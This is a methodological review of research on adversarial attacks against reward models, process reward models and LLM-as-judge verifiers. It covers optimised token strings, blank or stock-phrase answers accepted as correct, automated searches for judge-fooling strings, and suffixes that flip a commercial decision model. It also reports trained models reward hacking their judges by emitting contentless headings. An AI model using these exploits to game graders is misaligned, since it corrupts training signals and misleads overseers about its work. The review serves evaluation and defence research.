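The table sets the available comparisons for the Llama model beside two that the study did not make.

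| Text | What it shares with the finished attack | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random tokens | Length | −3.42 |
| Untrained attacker's output | The mapping and some repetition | About −17 |
| Attack cut to 1,792 tokens | Tokens and order, without the last part | About +7 |
| Attack with its tokens shuffled | Tokens, their frequencies and length | Not tested |
| Attack with its tokens relabelled | Length and the pattern of repetition | Not tested |
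| Finished attack, identity mapping | Everything | +33.64 |

A missing test is to shuffle the tokens, keeping the same number of each reserved token and fragment. If shuffled text still scored above 30, the reward model would be vulnerable to the tokens themselves rather than their order, and thousands of other strings would exploit it equally well. If the score fell below zero, the order would matter too. As with the suffixes for judges, shuffling short blocks as well as single tokens would show whether the attack depends on fragments that have to stay together.

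Relabelling does the reverse. The experimenter would replace each distinct token in the finished attack with another random token everywhere it occurs, leaving the pattern of repetition unchanged. A high score would mean that the reward model is vulnerable to long repetitive text of almost any content, which is closer to general confusion than to an exploit of particular tokens. Both controls need only a few hundred more scores from a model the researchers had already queried throughout training.

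The attackers for the two mappings searched separately for high-scoring strings, and the researchers report distinct token patterns for different mappings and targets. If only a handful of strings scored highly, two separate searches would be unlikely to find different ones. High-scoring strings are therefore probably numerous, even if they are far too rare for uniform sampling to find.

### A jump near full length

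To see how length affected the score, the researchers cut attack responses short at 256-token intervals and scored what remained. Below 1,024 tokens, both reward models gave low or negative scores. On the Llama model, the score was only about +7 at 1,792 tokens, well short of GPT-5's +17.48, but it rose above +30 at the full 2,048.

The random strings therefore have to be as long as the attack. If the researchers had compared the full attack with random strings of 200 tokens, they could not have told whether the tokens or the length produced the score. The attack's vocabulary is probably not enough by itself either, because a response cut to half its length has the same kind of tokens and the same repetition but scores badly.

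The researchers conclude that the attack exploits a length-dependent failure in which certain patterns trigger extreme scores only in a long enough sequence. But cutting off the end of a string removes its final tokens as well as shortening it. Reward models of this type usually compute their score at the final token, so the tokens just before it could have an unusually large influence. The attacker may have learned an effective ending and filled the space before it with text that matters little.

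Cutting tokens from the front of a response would test whether its high score comes from its ending or its length. If the last 256 tokens scored highly on their own, the ending would be responsible. If they scored badly, and a response with a few hundred tokens missing from the front also lost most of its score, length would be the better explanation. A third possibility is that training fitted the attack to one length, because training rewarded complete responses and did not favour text that still scores highly when truncated.

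### One hundred tokens on three models

Tiwari and colleagues searched for one short string that would raise a PRM's average score when added to eight flawed solutions, which they otherwise left unchanged. The solutions were to problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. They then added the string to eight solutions from the 2025 competition that they had not used in the search.

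Their optimiser can't follow a gradient from one token to another, because tokens are separate items with nothing in between. It therefore gives each position in the string a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary and adjusts those. The objective is

average reward − λ × entropy

The entropy at a position is high when many tokens are possible and zero when one token has all the probability. The weight λ rises from 0.0001 to 0.1 over 1,000 iterations, which pushes each position toward a single real token.

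| PRM | Tokens added | Reward in training | Reward on new solutions | Region around optimised tokens | Region around random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0 | 0.237 | 0.305 | | |
| | 1 | 0.289 | 0.335 | 1.057 | 1.017 |
| | 50 | 0.576 | 0.529 | 1.372 | 0.853 |
| | 100 | 0.954 | 0.924 | 1.495 | 0.689 |
| Skywork 7B | 0 | 0.287 | 0.320 | | |
| | 1 | 0.222 | 0.261 | 0.797 | 0.681 |
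| | 50 | 0.352 | 0.389 | 1.074 | 0.802 |
| | 100 | 0.346 | 0.377 | 1.032 | 0.715 |
| Qwen 7B | 0 | 0.658 | 0.287 | | |
| | 1 | 0.355 | 0.309 | 1.420 | 1.420 |
| | 50 | 0.354 | 0.282 | 1.386 | 0.956 |
| | 100 | 0.437 | 0.245 | 1.570 | 0.421 |

On the smallest model, eight new solutions are enough to establish a large effect. Rewards can't exceed 1, so an average of 0.924 means that even the lowest of the eight scored at least 0.39, and the string can't have worked on just a few of them. The results for the larger models are much less certain. One solution rising by 0.46 would account for the whole gain on Skywork 7B with 100 tokens, and one falling by 0.34 would account for the loss on Qwen. The study used one random seed and reports no intervals for these averages.

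The successful strings consisted mostly of connecting words from mathematical writing and formatting tokens. Tiwari and colleagues infer that the small PRM responds to the style of reasoning. A control could test this by drawing 100 tokens at random from that group. If those also raised the reward to 0.9, any text that sounds mathematical would have the same effect, and the optimiser would have added little. Tokens drawn from the whole vocabulary can't test this, because few of them belong to the group.

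The single-token results suggest that the optimiser sometimes missed good tokens. On both larger PRMs, the best token it found gave a lower reward in training than adding nothing. Perhaps every token lowers the reward in that position, or perhaps the optimiser failed to find a better one. Scoring every token would settle this without an optimiser or a random sample. Christian and colleagues scored whole vocabularies of up to 256,000 tokens, and trying about 150,000 tokens on eight solutions would take 1.2 million scores. The result would show exactly how many tokens do better than the one the optimiser found.

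By contrast, when Tiwari and colleagues let the optimiser choose any vector in the small PRM's input space, even one that matched no real token, a single vector raised the reward substantially. Requiring real tokens evidently restricts the optimiser a great deal, as one would expect from the results on images, where it can move in any direction.

### A larger region without a higher reward

The last two columns of the table show the study's random control. Tiwari and colleagues varied the added tokens around the chosen string, recorded the average reward for the training solutions at each point, and calculated the volume under the resulting surface. They did the same around random tokens. A larger volume is meant to show that the reward stays high even if an attacker gets the string slightly wrong.

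With 100 tokens on the Qwen model, the region was 3.7 times as large around the optimised string as around the random one, yet the reward on new solutions fell. The team's explanation is that the weakness belongs to particular solutions and doesn't transfer. But the attack also failed on the solutions used to optimise the string, whose average reward fell from 0.658 with nothing added to 0.437 with the optimised string.

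The table suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the ratio is large mainly because 100 random tokens reduced the volume so much. Between one token and 100, the volume around random tokens fell from 1.420 to 0.421, while the volume around the optimised string rose only from 1.420 to 1.570. On the small Skywork model, the volume around the optimised string grew by 0.438 and the volume around random tokens shrank by 0.328, so even there a good part of the contrast comes from the control shrinking.

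The volumes also give a rough estimate of the reward with random tokens in place, which the study doesn't report. The volume under a surface is the surface's average height times the area below it, and that area is 4 if the surface covers a square with sides of length 2. An area of 4 is plausible because dividing the optimised volumes by 4 gives averages that don't exceed the reward at the centre in any of the nine rows. Dividing the random volumes by 4 gives the middle column here.

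| PRM | Nothing added | 100 random tokens (estimate) | 100 optimised tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.237 | 0.17 | 0.954 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.287 | 0.18 | 0.346 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.658 | 0.11 | 0.437 |

If these estimates are right, the optimised string scored higher than random tokens on all three models, and the margin was larger on Qwen (about 0.33) than on Skywork 7B (0.17). But on Qwen the optimised string lowered the score of the unedited solution, though by less than random tokens did. It would look like a successful attack if random tokens were the only comparison, so the unedited solution is as necessary a baseline as the random string.

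Tiwari and colleagues attribute Qwen's resistance to its use of the lowest step score, since raising one step's score can lower another's. The estimate suggests an additional cause. On this model, the random text has to go before the solution, where it seems to lower the PRM's scores for solutions that had scored fairly well. The optimiser then has to recover that loss before it can raise the score above its original level.

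### Ordinary rewording and deliberate errors

In a separate test, the same team used GPT-4o to make eight kinds of edit to existing solutions. Four kept the meaning and four introduced a mismatch or a flaw. The table gives the average change in reward, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Edit | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| More words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
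| Fewer words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Solution paired with another question | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| Unfounded assumption added | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Question removed | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

Edits that keep the meaning barely changed the scores. Tiwari and colleagues had already concluded in an earlier version of the study, presented in 2025, that PRMs are generally robust to superficial edits. The reordering here only swaps clauses within a step, so its small effect doesn't conflict with the much larger effects Shihab and colleagues found when they moved whole steps.

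The small spread is partly a result of how the team checked the edits. GPT-4o tested every rewording for equivalence, but people reviewed only the pairs whose reward had changed by more than 0.5. Reviewers could therefore catch and drop a faulty edit that changed the score a lot, but not one that barely changed it. This makes a PRM look more stable than it is. A blind review of a random sample would avoid the problem.

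Tiwari and colleagues' account of the damaging edits doesn't match their summary statistics either. They say that Skywork reliably penalises a solution paired with the wrong question, with most changes near −0.8, and that Qwen largely fails to detect the mismatch. But Qwen's average fall is larger than Skywork's. Skywork's mean change is −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so no more than about 15% of its scores can have fallen by 0.8 or more, whatever the shape of the distribution. Either the plot or the summary must be wrong, so this edit is weak evidence about which PRM's scores depend more on the question.

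A more basic limitation of these edits as controls for the token attack is that they cover only the two larger PRMs, while the attack worked only on the smallest, Skywork 1.5B. Nobody knows how much an ordinary rewording changes that model's score.

### Rephrasing without a baseline

The same gap weakens the study's best-known figure. Tiwari and colleagues attribute 43% of the gain from reinforcement learning against Skywork 1.5B to style. Rephrasing the trained model's answers lowered their average reward from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model's answers averaged 0.246, but the team did not rephrase them, which would have been the natural control.

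Without it, the drop of 0.169 combines two effects. One is the loss of whatever wording the model learned in order to please the PRM. The other is anything rephrasing does to every answer, for instance because the PRM happens to dislike GPT-4o's phrasing. Subtracting the second from the first requires a fourth average:

style effect = (trained − trained, rephrased) − (untrained − untrained, rephrased)

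If rephrasing lowers the untrained model's average score by 0.02, as it did for ordinary solutions on Skywork 7B, the style effect is 0.149, or 38% of the 0.395 gain. If rephrasing instead lowers every score by 26%, the untrained average falls by 0.065 and style accounts for 26% of the gain. Style's share could exceed 43% if rephrasing improves the untrained model's answers.

There is reason to expect some general effect, because Wu and colleagues found that small wording changes could seriously degrade leading reward models. They cut the damage by about half on one difficult part of RewardBench by training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores.

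Rephrasing may also lower scores because of how the answers were selected. Training favours high-scoring answers, and a high PRM score may depend partly on accidents of wording. Any rewriting would lose those accidents, even if the trained model had learned no recognisable style. To control for this, evaluators can rephrase answers from the untrained model that already score around 0.64. If their scores also fall to about 0.47, the drop comes from selecting answers for their high scores. If they fall less, the trained model has learned something about style in particular.

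Tiwari and colleagues' lay summary for ICML 2026 reports that rewording a correct solution hardly changes its grade, but also that PRMs reward answers for merely sounding like careful reasoning. Both can be true because GPT-4o rewords solutions without regard to the score, which changes it little on average, whereas training searches thousands of answers for the wordings that raise it. Random noise rarely fools an image classifier for the same reason. The two findings come from different PRMs, however, so the study doesn't show both for any one model.

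On Qwen, reinforcement learning also succeeded where the optimised tokens had failed. The trained model wrote an opening sentence that made no mathematical claim, so the PRM had no step to fault, whereas adding a string to a solution leaves the wrong step in place for the PRM to find. The right control for the trained model's attack is therefore other short texts that make no mathematical claim, not random tokens added to a solution.

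## When a blank answer or a stock phrase is accepted as correct

Many verifiers accept short texts that make no mathematical claim, so these texts can fail as neutral filler even though they contain nothing to approve. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, submitted ten such texts as complete answers, and one judge accepted them about 80% of the time. A verifier built for checking answers accepted a single blank space on 66.8% of the problems in MATH, the larger collection that MATH-500 comes from. In a study of that verifier, a control that used a blank space as filler would have looked like a successful attack.

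### Ten answers without content

Zhao and colleagues began the project after a training run went wrong. They were training a language model with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, which received the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and output yes or no. The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of its answers contained only the same short heading announcing a line of thought. The judge marked about 90% of the answers correct.

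The team then tested ten answers with no content: a blank space, three punctuation marks, two stock phrases that introduce a solution, and the word for "solution" in four languages. Ten existing judges graded each one as an answer to about 18,000 questions from five datasets. None of them can be correct, so every acceptance is an error. The table gives the acceptance rates for five of the judges on MATH.

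| Whole answer | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | General-Verifier | Omni-Judge | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank space | 92.4% | 70.0% | 66.8% | 49.4% | 29.0% |
| Full stop | 91.3% | 78.6% | 1.3% | 4.8% | 7.3% |
| Colon | 91.7% | 86.6% | 8.3% | 43.4% | 10.0% |
| Heading announcing a line of thought | 88.7% | 87.8% | 55.2% | 38.6% | 22.3% |
| Word for "solution", English | 88.5% | 88.6% | 0.6% | 27.0% | 35.9% |
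| Word for "solution", Japanese | 86.5% | 55.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Average of all ten | 87.7% | 78.7% | 13.8% | 23.4% | 17.5% |

Across all five datasets, the average acceptance rates were 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 14.6% for GPT-4o, 12.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 6.0% for o1. Acceptance also depended heavily on the questions. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space as correct on 57.7% of MATH problems but on almost none of 6,000 questions from a range of school and university subjects.

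### Neutral for one verifier only

Suppose an attack gets General-Verifier to accept 60% of wrong answers on MATH. That is 58.7 points higher than the rate for a full stop, but 6.8 points lower than the rate for a blank space. Both controls are one character long and contain no information about the problem, so a researcher who had tried only one would have had no reason to doubt the result.

Tiny changes to a filler can also matter. Zhao and colleagues found that on GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted the English word "solution" 7.6% of the time with an article before it and 36.6% of the time with a colon after it.

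The claim that a filler is neutral is therefore a hypothesis about one verifier, one task and one set of instructions. The filler that had almost no effect on Math-Shepherd in *EST-PRM* might have a large effect if any of these changed. To test the hypothesis, evaluators can try several fillers and report the results for all of them, not just the most successful. If every filler has a low success rate, any of them can serve as a baseline. If the rates are all high, as with Llama-3-70B, that is the main finding, and an attack that succeeds 90% of the time on the same problems has added nothing.

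### Exploitation, confusion or a default to yes

When an attack adds text to an answer, the direction in which the judge's verdicts flip helps distinguish exploitation from confusion. This test doesn't work when the attack replaces the whole answer, because every submission is then wrong and the judge's only possible error is to accept one.

A judge that guessed at random would accept about half of the answers with no content, but Llama-3-70B accepted a blank space on 95.1% of AIME problems, so its errors clearly lean toward acceptance. This could be because the judge accepts nearly everything, because it accepts whenever it finds nothing to compare, or because it has learned to reward particular texts.

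Measuring how often the judge accepts ordinary wrong answers tests the first possibility. This base rate varies widely. *Checking the Checkers*, a review of verifier errors, reports that one LLM verifier had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on MATH-500, while the reward model AceMath-7B-RM wrongly accepted only 2.0% of incorrect answers on other test sets and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. An attack success rate of 35% would be almost no evidence of an effect on the first verifier, because it barely exceeds the base rate, but would be strong evidence of one on the second.

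Adding more judges doesn't reliably remove this kind of bias, because judges tend to make the same errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that nine frontier judges together are worth only about two independent votes.

Llama-3-70B was 92.5% accurate on VerifyBench, a set of answers with human labels. If half of those answers are wrong, it accepted at most 15% of the wrong ones, compared with 80.6% of contentless answers. On MATH, it accepted ten unrelated texts at similar rates, between 70% and 92%. This pattern fits a judge that accepts by default when an answer is missing. An attacker can use this behavior, but by the definitions used for other attacks it is closer to confusion than to targeted exploitation, because the particular text hardly matters.

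General-Verifier is more selective. It accepted the blank space and the heading, but almost never the full stop or any of the words for "solution". A later experiment in *AdvJudge-Zero* suggests why. The researchers trained a small model with General-Verifier's verdict as the reward, and all five runs collapsed. When a solution broke off without an answer, the verifier wrote one in its reasoning and then approved it. A blank or an unfinished heading may be more likely than a full stop to trigger this.

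Zhao and colleagues propose a similar explanation for large judges, based on noticing that Claude 4 Sonnet sometimes solved the question itself and compared the reference with its own solution, ignoring the submitted answer. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, presents this behavior as the root cause of the weakness, but the evidence is mixed. Removing the question from the prompt, which leaves the judge nothing to solve, cut Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so something else must explain most of the errors there.

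A judge that relies on its own solutions should accept fewer blanks on problems it can't solve. Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate was lower on AIME (54.0%) than on the much easier GSM8K, but Llama-3-70B's was higher on AIME (89.1%) than on GSM8K (83.4%).

Asking a judge to reason before answering can make it accept filler more often. With step-by-step reasoning and a majority vote over five replies, Qwen2.5-7B's acceptance rate for a filler answer on GSM8K rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. The filler was fairly neutral only under the prompt without reasoning.

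### Training a verifier to reject them

Zhao and colleagues also trained a verifier to resist these answers. To 160,000 ordinary graded answers, they added 20,000 opening sentences from solutions, all labelled as incorrect. None of the added sentences matched the ten test inputs. The control is an earlier verifier trained from the same base model on only the ordinary answers.

| Verifier | Average acceptance | Highest rate for any input and dataset |
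|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no verifier training | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Trained on ordinary answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Trained on ordinary answers and openings | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Most of the fall in the average came with the ordinary training data, although the two trained verifiers also used a different prompt from the base model. The added openings had more effect on the worst cases. On NaturalReasoning, acceptance of a blank space fell from 11.5% to 0.1%, even though the added examples were sentences. The verifier seems to have learned to detect a missing answer, not just to reject certain phrases. It didn't become much stricter in general, since its accuracy on VerifyBench was 94.5%, against 95.0% for the verifier trained without the openings.

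### Searching for more of them

*AdvJudge-Zero* automates the search for strings that fool a judge model. A language model proposes continuations of a judging prompt, up to seven tokens long, and the method keeps those that change the judge's answer from no to yes. In the study's latest version, these strings fooled six general-purpose models on more than 90% of prompts in 22 of 24 model-dataset combinations.

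That figure is the share of prompts on which at least one string in the pool fools the judge, and the pools are large. For Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, the top-ranked string fooled the judge on 32.7% of prompts, the top 70 together on 71.0%, and all 936 on 99.85%. Even weak strings can produce such a total. If each of 936 strings fooled the judge on its own random 1% of prompts, at least one would work on 99.99% of them. The median rate for a single string, 30.3%, is much better evidence of a real weakness.

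The study reports no success rate for random strings, either singly or in pools of the same size. Judges accepted only 0–2% of plain wrong answers, so they do not accept answers indiscriminately. But a wrong answer both lacks the contentless string and contains an answer. To separate these two differences, the study would need to compare the string with other contentless text, starting with an empty answer.

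Results for the judge Qwen3-30B suggest that it would often accept an empty answer. When the researchers used this judge to train a small model in 20 runs, ten on MATH and ten on GSM8K, it wrongly approved 13,190 answers, 88% of them empty. When they added strings to a short wrong answer, the judge's any-string rate was only 23.0%, compared with 98.3% when they replaced the answer, using a somewhat different pool. Much of this judge's weakness evidently comes from how it treats a missing answer.

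Omni-Judge has a more specific weakness. Adding strings to wrong answers fooled it on 58.1% of prompts. Among strings found with other model families, removing those that contained special formatting tokens, role names, verdict words or labels such as "answer" cut Omni-Judge's replacement rate from 30.4% to 1.4%, but Qwen3-30B's only from 98.3% to 94.5%. Omni-Judge was apparently responding to particular markers, as in targeted exploitation, whereas Qwen3-30B also accepted ordinary text. A single everyday interjection fooled Qwen3-30B on 50% to 87% of prompts, depending on the dataset.

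When the researchers ran the search directly on Omni-Judge, they found 526 successful strings. The study's filter removed 491 of them because they contained a reference answer, and each of the other 35 worked on only one prompt.

The study does use a random control inside the judge. For each successful string, the researchers recorded the last layer's activations with and without the string. They averaged the differences and compared the result with the direction that separates no from yes. On Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine was −0.175, and the negative sign indicates a shift toward yes. Cosines for random directions had a standard deviation of 0.017, about 1/√d for a layer with d = 3,584 dimensions, so the result is about ten standard deviations from chance.

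This evidence is weaker than it sounds. A string counts as successful only if it changes the judge's answer from no to yes, so a shift toward yes is almost guaranteed. The researchers acknowledge this when they decline to call the shift a causal mechanism. Random directions are also a poor substitute for random text, which may tend to move activations in a few particular directions. Activations recorded under random strings would be a better control.

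Some judges resist the single-token attack. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026) tried it on five AI judges in a security-testing system. The attack flipped at most 20% of cases, and three of the judges never changed their verdict. A fixed rule in the same system, which looked for marker strings in a response, failed in every case.

### Judging against a false reference

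Another control keeps the submission the same and changes the reference answer the judge compares it with. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems* (Liu, Kondo and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the judge evaluates each submission twice, once against the true answer and once against a deliberately false one. An honest answer should pass only the first. If a submission passes both, the verdict doesn't depend on the reference answer, and the method flags an attack.

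One of their questions is which city hosted the 2002 Winter Olympics. Suppose the false reference is "Penguin". The last two rows of the table extend the example to a blank answer.

| Submission | True reference: Salt Lake City | False reference: Penguin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Salt Lake City" in a sentence | Accept | Reject | Correct |
| "Denver" | Reject | Not needed | Wrong |
| The question in other words | Accept | Accept | Attack |
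| Blank, judge defaults to yes | Accept | Accept | Attack |
| Blank, judge solves the question itself | Accept | Reject | Correct |

The control needs no matching for length or strangeness, because the submission is identical in both evaluations. But it misses the case in the last row. If the judge solves the question itself, its solution will match the true reference and not the false one, so the blank gets full credit. This case falls outside Liu and colleagues' definition of a blind attack, which requires that the verdict not depend on the true answer. Removing the question, as Zhao and colleagues did, would help catch it.

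Liu and colleagues tested the method on 600 questions from six datasets. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, a wrong answer and a reworded version of the question, which served as the attack. The table gives counts out of 600 for five of the seven judges.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Attacks accepted | Attacks flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 5 | 599 | 598 | 0 |
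| GPT-4o | 7 | 575 | 571 | 19 |
| Gemma-12B | 13 | 481 | 466 | 28 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 17 | 371 | 243 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 502 | 523 | 451 | 375 |

The results for Llama-3.1-8B show why the base rate matters. Its attack success rate was 87.2%, similar to GPT-4o's 95.8%, but it also accepted 83.7% of ordinary wrong answers. The attack therefore added only 3.5 points for Llama, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.5 to 7.5, compared with 94.7 points for GPT-4o. The Llama figures may overstate how often it accepted answers, because it sometimes returned no verdict and the researchers counted that as an error. Llama's high acceptance rate also caused problems with the false reference, when the method flagged 375 of its 600 correct answers as attacks.

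The wording of the prompts explains the stronger judges' results more simply than a hidden weakness does. The standard prompt tells the judge to output 1 if the submission "aligns with the question", and a reworded question arguably does. The prompt with the false reference asks for a 1 even if the submission only rephrases the question. A judge that accepts the attack with both prompts is following its instructions, which may be why o1 did so almost every time and GPT-3.5-turbo much less often. Testing the judges with a prompt that asks only whether the submission matches the reference would show how many of these acceptances come from the prompts' wording.

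## Short suffixes against a commercial decision model

The wording of the prompts may explain why judges accepted the attack in the false-reference experiment. Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) make such explanations easier to test in *FlipJev*, a study of the commercial model Jev, by asking about each attacked text in four different ways. Jev, which TypeSafe released in September 2026, is a decision model. A developer supplies a text and a question with fixed answer options, and Jev returns a probability for each option without generating text. Liu et al. searched for short suffixes that turn Jev's correct "yes" answers into "no". They found one suffix for each of nine sets of documents, and together these flipped 43% of the documents not used in the search. A neutral note, the search's starting text and shuffled versions of the suffixes flipped none. Unlike the study of two open judges, this one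 clearly tested its shuffled suffixes on the same documents as the attack.

### Ten documents for the search, thirty for the test

The documents range from questions of about 15 tokens to scientific papers of nearly 3,000. Each set has its own yes/no question, such as whether a news text is about sports. The team kept only documents for which "yes" is correct and Jev gave "yes" a probability of at least 0.8. From each set, it drew ten of these at random for the search and 30 others for the test (24 in one set), for a total of 264 test documents.

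The search uses only the probabilities that Jev returns. It makes small random changes to the words of a suffix, keeps the versions that most raise the average probability of "no" on the ten documents, and continues for up to 5,000 versions. With that many tries, it could easily find a suffix that works only on those ten. The held-out documents guard against this because the search didn't use them. They don't rule out general confusion, because a text that confuses Jev about ten news stories would probably confuse it about thirty more.

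Each question has a list of forbidden words so that "yes" stays the right answer. For example, a suffix for the sports question can't contain "sport", "team" or "league", so it can't add a mention of the subject. Liu, Wang and Xiao left film reviews out of their totals because added text can change a review's sentiment. They rely on the word lists for the other sets and report no human check of the edited documents.

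The lists work less well for two of the nine sets. In one, each document is a single short question, and the task is to decide whether it asks about a person. The suffix is nearly as long as the document and looks like a second question, so it is not obvious which one Jev should classify. In the other, the task is to decide whether a text's main topic is space, and the suffix names a different topic, which the lists allow because they forbid only words for the subject itself. In the other seven sets, the suffixes flipped 87 of 210 documents (41%), so the overall result doesn't depend on these two.

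### The suffix beside its controls

For this table, the team sent ten fresh queries about each document and counted a flip when most answers were "no". "Label word" means the word for the negative answer. Eight of the nine suffixes contain it.

| Text added to the document | Flips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 264 | 0% |
| Neutral note | 0 of 264 | 0% |
| Starting text, before any search | 0 of 264 | 0% |
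| Five standard injected commands | 0 of 1,320 | 0% |
| Universal suffix | 114 of 264 | 43% |
| Universal suffix, tested again | 122 of 264 | 46% |
| Suffix with its tokens shuffled | 0 of 264 | 0% |
| Suffix with the label word reversed | 8 of 240 | 3% |
| Suffix without the label word | 0 of 240 | 0% |
| Label word alone | 0 of 240 | 0% |
| Suffix without one framing word | 8 of 180 | 4% |

The totals differ because some suffixes lack the word in question.

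The neutral note has four words and the suffixes have 10 to 27 tokens, so the note alone can't rule out length as an explanation. The shuffled suffixes do rule it out, because they contain the same material in the same place. Shuffling probably keeps words whole, since the search stores a suffix as a list of words and punctuation marks, so broken words are unlikely to explain why the shuffled suffixes lose their effect.

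The starting text is a stricter control than its name suggests, because the team wrote it in a form on which 16 earlier searches on emails had converged. Without further search, it flipped the model's decision on 2 of 30 unseen emails, while the finished email suffix flipped 14. It flipped no decisions on the nine document sets, so further search was essential there.

Deleting the framing word removed every flip in five of the six sets where the team could test it. The word makes no request, so deleting it should have had little effect if Jev were following the suffix as an instruction. Reversing the label word left flips only in the set of short questions, where any added question may make the right answer less clear.

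Most of these controls had one try per document set, whereas the attack had thousands. A smaller experiment gave three methods the same budget of 1,500 queries per email on three long emails. Random edits to a starting text, made without using Jev's answers, never raised the probability of "no" above 0.07. The two methods that used the answers each flipped the decision on one email. Three emails is a small sample, and random edits mostly test texts close to the starting one, but the result suggests that repeated trying alone achieves very little here.

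The 43% success rate has an interval of 37–49% if each document counts as an independent trial. But there were only nine suffixes, and their success rates ranged from 10% to 67%. Treating the nine sets as a sample of possible tasks widens the interval for the average rate to about 27–60%.

### Repeated queries

Jev doesn't always return the same probabilities for the same request. On attacked emails, the standard deviation between identical queries was 0.03–0.04, which is enough to produce false successes in a long search. Suppose a suffix gives "no" a probability of 0.45 on average, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.035. A single query will exceed 0.5 about 8% of the time. A search that tries 50 such suffixes has a 98% chance of at least one apparent success.

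The team therefore repeats the query three times after an apparent success and accepts the suffix only if the decision flips again in at least two of the repeats. In the example, a near miss passes both stages about once in 800 tries, and the chance of accepting at least one of the 50 falls from 98% to about 6%.

The team also searched for a separate suffix for each of 180 other documents, using up to 2,000 queries per document, and succeeded on 58. When it sent ten new queries for each success, the decision flipped at least six times for 50 of the 58. The other eight were presumably close to the threshold. The procedure makes this more likely because, after a success, it keeps deleting words from the suffix as long as a single query still flips the decision, which reduces any margin the suffix had.

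These 58 successes are a rate of 32%, lower than the rate for universal suffixes on documents that weren't used to find them. For encyclopedia entries, single-document searches succeeded 5% of the time and universal suffixes 63%. A universal search scores each version of the suffix on ten documents, so it may use about 50,000 queries, 25 times as many as a search for one document. Many of the documents for which the single-document search failed were probably just as vulnerable as the rest.

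### What 0 of 264 establishes

A control that never flips a document could still have a small rate of flips. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in 264 independent documents is (1 − p)²⁶⁴. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)²⁶⁴ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives 264 × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So

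p ≈ 3/264 ≈ 1.1%

This is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on an event's rate at about 3/n after n trials without the event. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it for samples of more than 30, to doctors who read of operations with a complication rate of zero. The limit is one-sided, and the kind of two-sided interval that Liu, Wang and Xiao report for the attack would put it at 1.4%. Either way, the neutral note can account for at most about one percentage point of the 43%.

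For a single set of 30 documents, the rule allows a flip rate of up to 10%. The suffixes for news texts and for scientific abstracts each flipped 3 of 30, so the flip counts alone can't establish an effect in those two sets. The average probability of "no" can, because it was at most 0.09 in every set without a suffix, and the suffixes raised it to 0.36 and 0.42 in these two.

The rule also assumes independent trials. The team reports no flips in 10,240 tests of injected commands on emails, which would put the limit at 0.03%. But 1,920 of those tests come from 40 emails, each with several injections, questions and repeats. If tests on the same email tend to agree, that part of the experiment counts as only 40 trials, and its limit is 7.5% instead of 0.16%. The shuffled suffixes have a similar weakness, since the team shuffled each suffix only once. None of the nine shuffles flipped anything,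 but the exact equation still allows up to 28% of shuffles to work on at least some documents.

The 1.1% limit also does not apply to every neutral text or every decision. *JevOut* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) took 508 items that Jev had answered correctly and added to each one a neutral sentence written for it. Eleven answers (2.2%) changed to one particular wrong option. Those items included uncertain decisions, whereas Liu, Wang and Xiao kept only confident ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) repeated requests and found that every verdict that changed had an average probability within 0.1 of one half. By selecting confident documents, Liu, Wang and Xiao therefore made it almost certain that the arm with no suffix would show no flips.

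The zero success rate for injected commands may not carry over to other decisions either. *JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested fixed templates on a wider range of decisions, again with no confidence requirement, and they moved the same version of Jev to a chosen wrong answer in 7.5% of attempts.

### Two answers from the same request

Every request to Jev included two versions of the question about the document: a yes/no statement, which the search attacked, and a choice between options named "yes" and "no". It also repeated each version with a warning to treat the text as untrusted and ignore any instructions in it. The choice answer is a useful control because it is based on the same document and suffix as the yes/no answer. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) found that questions in the same request hardly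 affect each other. Adding up to 128 others changed the average probability by less than 0.001.

In five of the nine sets, the suffix kept the whole form of the starting text. The results for those five sets differ sharply from the results for the other four.

| Question | Flips in these five sets (150 documents) | Flips in the other four (114 documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 80 | 42 |
| Yes/no, with warning | 148 | 7 |
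| Choice | 0 | 34 |
| Choice, with warning | 0 | 8 |

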